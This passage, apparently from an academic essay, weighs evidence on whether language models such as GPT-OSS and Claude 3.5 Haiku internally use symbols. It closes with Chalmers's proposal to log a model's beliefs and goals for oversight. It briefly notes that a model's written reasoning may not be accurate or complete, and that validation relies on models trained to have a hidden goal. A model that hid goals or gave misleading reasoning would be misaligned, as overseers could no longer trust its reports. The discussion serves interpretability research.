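McCoy and colleagues defend limitivism, Smolensky's 1988 proposal that networks approach symbol systems in the limit but only ever realise them approximately. Unlike eliminativists, limitivists think symbols describe something important about a network's internal workings. Unlike implementationalists, they expect that description to always be approximate.

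Role-filler equations and the edits based on them worked very well but not perfectly. Because the edits changed GPT-OSS's answers as predicted, they are good evidence against the strongest eliminativist view. The evidence against implementationalism is weaker, since some edits may have failed because the equation was poor, not because the network departs from symbols. An implementationalist could also reply that a computer with an unreliable memory chip still runs its program.

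Departures that depend on meaning are harder to dismiss as faults. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the heads that repeated "Sally" after "Aunt" relied partly on Sally being the name of an aunt, which a purely formal copying rule wouldn't need. Griffiths and colleagues similarly report that knowledge about the world interferes with how both people and language models judge whether an argument is valid. But a symbol system could include symbols for such meanings, so an implementationalist can accommodate these results with a more complicated program.

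Limitivism's main weakness is that it doesn't specify the limit. McCoy and colleagues mention more training, more computation, greater numerical precision and less noise as candidates, and each would lead to a different test. If the relevant limit is network size, for instance, the equation should fit better as models grow.

They also suggest that the departures may help networks combine rule-like processing with the fuzzier, statistical side of language. If so, there is no reason to expect training to remove them, and networks might never match any symbol system exactly, however large they become.

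### Why do idealised encodings decode better?

The most direct argument for limitivism is that a decoder trained on GPT-OSS's own vectors at full stops did better with the role-filler equation's versions of those vectors than with the originals. McCoy and colleagues think this is because the equation removes noise from a symbolic structure.

A simpler explanation for much of the improvement may be that the equation has access to the right answer, because it computes its vector from the words of the sentence and their positions. Suppose the real vector has partly lost the subject, and has values of 0.4 for *cats* and 0.5 for *dogs*. The decoder will write "dogs". The equation starts from the actual sentence, so its vector has *cats* at full strength and no *dogs*, which restores lost information as well as removing noise.

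The decoder must still rely on directions that the equation also uses, since a decoder that relied on something unrelated would have produced nonsense. The result therefore shows that the equation matches part of what the decoder learned to read. It doesn't show that the model's vectors are imperfect versions of a clean symbolic vector, because a system in which words compete to varying degrees, without approximating a discrete structure, could give the same result.

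Whether information in a vector is noise also depends on what the vector is used for. The vector at a full stop probably contains information about the topic, the tone and the likely next word. This information may cause errors in a decoder trained only to copy the sentence, but the language model may need it.

Several experiments could separate these explanations:

- Estimate the words and positions from the real vector alone, rebuild it with the equation, and see whether decoding still improves. This would remove the equation's access to the right answer.
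- Compare the equation with a generic way to remove noise, such as keeping only the directions along which the vectors vary most.
- Check whether the decoder's errors on real vectors are random or tend to confuse words with similar meanings.
- Give the cleaned vectors back to the language model and see whether it does better.

McCoy and colleagues' experiments on GPT-OSS come close to the last of these. The model got about a quarter of the syllogisms wrong, so replacing its encodings should have helped most there if noise in them were a major cause of its errors. Its accuracy on syllogisms hardly changed, so most of those errors seem to come from elsewhere.

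### Symbols in brains and in the training data

*Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (Piccinini, 2025) separates language-like structure from discrete symbols, which the debate so far has assumed go together. Piccinini argues that neuroscience rules out Fodor's classical version of the language of thought, in which the brain processes strings of digits much as an ordinary computer does. In the best-supported version, some neural representations mirror part of the structure of natural language, but the brain encodes them non-digitally and processes them in ways that depend on much more than their syntax.

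Piccinini counts a representation as language-like only if it has parts that act as subjects and predicates, combinations of these that act as simple sentences, and combinations of simple sentences that act as complex ones. A graded vector could meet this standard. Unlike limitivism, this view doesn't treat a digital symbol system as an ideal that the brain falls short of.

Piccinini's argument concerns brains, and its central premise doesn't carry over to language models because they run on digital chips, which could run a classical symbol system. But Piccinini also distinguishes hardware from architecture, meaning the organised components that process representations. A transformer's architecture mostly multiplies and adds vectors, so a non-digital language of thought may still describe it better than a classical one.

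Griffiths and colleagues argue that grammar and logic may describe the problem a language model has to solve, even if its internal process isn't symbolic. They draw on David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves and the process by which it solves it. For example, aerodynamics explains why a bird can fly, while feathers and muscles explain how it does so.

The training data fits this account. Language models learn from natural language, code and mathematics, which all come from symbolic systems, and their training may also use programs that check their reasoning. Griffiths and colleagues therefore think that symbol-like behaviour no longer shows that the underlying process is symbolic, in people or in networks.

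*Explainability Through Systematicity* makes a related distinction between the regularities in how someone thinks and the structure of what they think about. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Fodor took this as evidence of an internal language, but the two thoughts are also related in content. A network that learns the content well may handle both, whatever format it uses.

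These arguments show why behaviour is poor evidence, but they don't account for successful interventions. If moving an adjective's role inside GPT-OSS changes its output as predicted, then some of the structure is in the model's computation as well as in the task. McCoy, an author of both the 2025 and the 2026 papers, gives symbols a larger role in the later one.

### One concept in several languages

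If a language model has an internal language, its symbols shouldn't be tied to English words. Lindsey and colleagues tested this in 2025 by asking Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The attribution graphs for the three prompts shared features for smallness and for opposites. Other features tracked the language of the prompt and helped determine which word the model wrote.

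Each part of Haiku's computation could be changed separately. Replacing the features for opposites with features for synonyms changed the operation, replacing the features for "small" with features for "hot" changed the word it applied to, and replacing the language features changed the language of the answer. The proportion of features shared across languages was also more than twice as high in Haiku as in a smaller model.

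This is good evidence of abstract content, and the separate edits suggest something like an operation applied to an argument. But shared concepts don't establish that the model has a grammar. The prompts all had the same simple form, so they can't show how the model would combine these concepts in a nested sentence. The shared features were also more strongly connected to English outputs than to outputs in other languages.

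Results on an older model, GPT-J, suggest the opposite. Chalmers notes that edits to facts in the model seemed to depend on words more than concepts, with "cheese" and "fromage" handled quite separately. The difference could be due to scale or to method, since editing a stored fact is a different test from tracing a feature.

### New combinations

A language of thought should also let a network use familiar elements in new positions. Many networks have failed at this. In 2020, Kim and Linzen trained networks to turn English sentences into representations of their meaning. Some words, such as "hedgehog", appeared only as subjects in training but as objects in the test. The networks got 96 to 99% of ordinary test sentences right, but only 16 to 35% of those with new combinations.

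These numbers don't establish a fixed limit. In 2021, Csordás and colleagues raised a transformer's accuracy on the same test from 35% to 81% by changing details such as how it encoded positions and when training stopped. Griffiths and colleagues also discuss meta-learning, in which a network practises on many small learning problems that each require new combinations. Networks trained this way generalise much better, and their mistakes are closer to people's than those of purely symbolic models.

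Large language models do even better, but the accuracy of earlier ones still depended on how familiar the answer was. In a 2024 study, McCoy and others asked GPT-4 to decode a simple cipher. It was right 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one, although the rule was the same. Much stronger models have since appeared, and a model that can write a 13-million-line formal proof clearly handles many new combinations, but we can't infer from this whether it uses general rules to do so.

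McCoy and colleagues explain how networks with compositional encodings could still fail at compositional generalisation. Suppose a model stores one vector per word in a lookup table, and training has arranged the vectors so that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives "queen". If "queen" had never occurred in the training data, nothing would have moved its vector to the right place. The vectors for known words would still be systematic, but the model couldn't use that pattern to produce the missing one.

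The tests on unseen role-filler pairs don't rule this out, because McCoy and colleagues left the pairs out of the equation's training data but not the network's. A more demanding experiment would train a network without "hedgehog" as an object, then check whether its vector for a sentence with "hedgehog" as the object is where the equation predicts. If it isn't, the network has failed to build the representation, and if it is but the network's answer is wrong, later layers have failed to use it.

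Together with the cross-language results, these failures suggest that the networks have reusable concepts but combine them best in familiar ways. This fits both limitivism and an eliminativist account in which the rules are only regularities in the training data. The newest evidence also fits both, since GPT-OSS's encodings extended to unseen pairs in the language tasks but not in arithmetic.

### Logging what a network believes and wants

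For many purposes, we care less about the format of a network's representations than about what the network takes to be true and what it aims for. Chalmers uses the term "propositional interpretability" for the project of identifying a network's propositional attitudes, which are attitudes, such as belief or desire, toward propositions, such as "it is hot outside".

A list of active concepts isn't enough to tell what a model is representing. If "kill" and "humans" are active, the model could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even the full proposition isn't enough, because representing the start of a war as a fact is very different from representing it as a goal.

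Chalmers proposes thought logging, in which a second system would record an AI system's most important attitudes as it runs. A log for a chess program might record the goal of winning, a judgment that a certain queen move has an 80% chance of achieving it, and then the goal of making that move. Better logs would also record which attitudes led to later ones and which mechanisms were responsible.

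Logging a network's beliefs and goals wouldn't require a language of thought, because the network could have them without any internal sentences that express them. Chalmers avoids the dispute over whether AI systems have minds by defining generalised attitudes loosely enough to include a thermostat's representation of the current temperature and its goal of reaching a different one. A log could therefore be useful and accurate if it described the network without copying its internal format.

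Existing tools each provide part of what a log would need:

| Tool | What it offers | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing, which finds where restoring an activation restores a fact | Evidence about single facts | Unexpected propositions, and attitudes other than belief |
| Probes | Propositions that someone can label as true or false | Unlabelled propositions, and goals |
| Sparse autoencoders | An open-ended list of active concepts | How the concepts combine, and the attitude to them |
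| Written reasoning | Whole propositions, sometimes with goals and probabilities | Assurance that the text is accurate and complete |

Natural-language autoencoders, which appeared after Chalmers's paper, come closer because their open-ended descriptions can include goals. But the descriptions contain too many unsupported claims to serve as a reliable log.

Other obstacles would remain even with better tools. A system that believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*, so a complete log of its attitudes would be infinite, and someone has to decide which ones matter. What a representation is about may also depend on its connections to the outside world. On this view, a model's representation of water is about H₂O only because of how the model is connected to actual water, so what it is about couldn't be determined from the model's weights and activations alone. Chalmers suggests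 using descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here" when those connections are unknown.

Checking the log is probably the hardest part. We can compare a logged belief about an Othello board with the board itself, but we usually have no independent record of a goal. The best tests so far therefore use models that researchers have trained to have a hidden goal.
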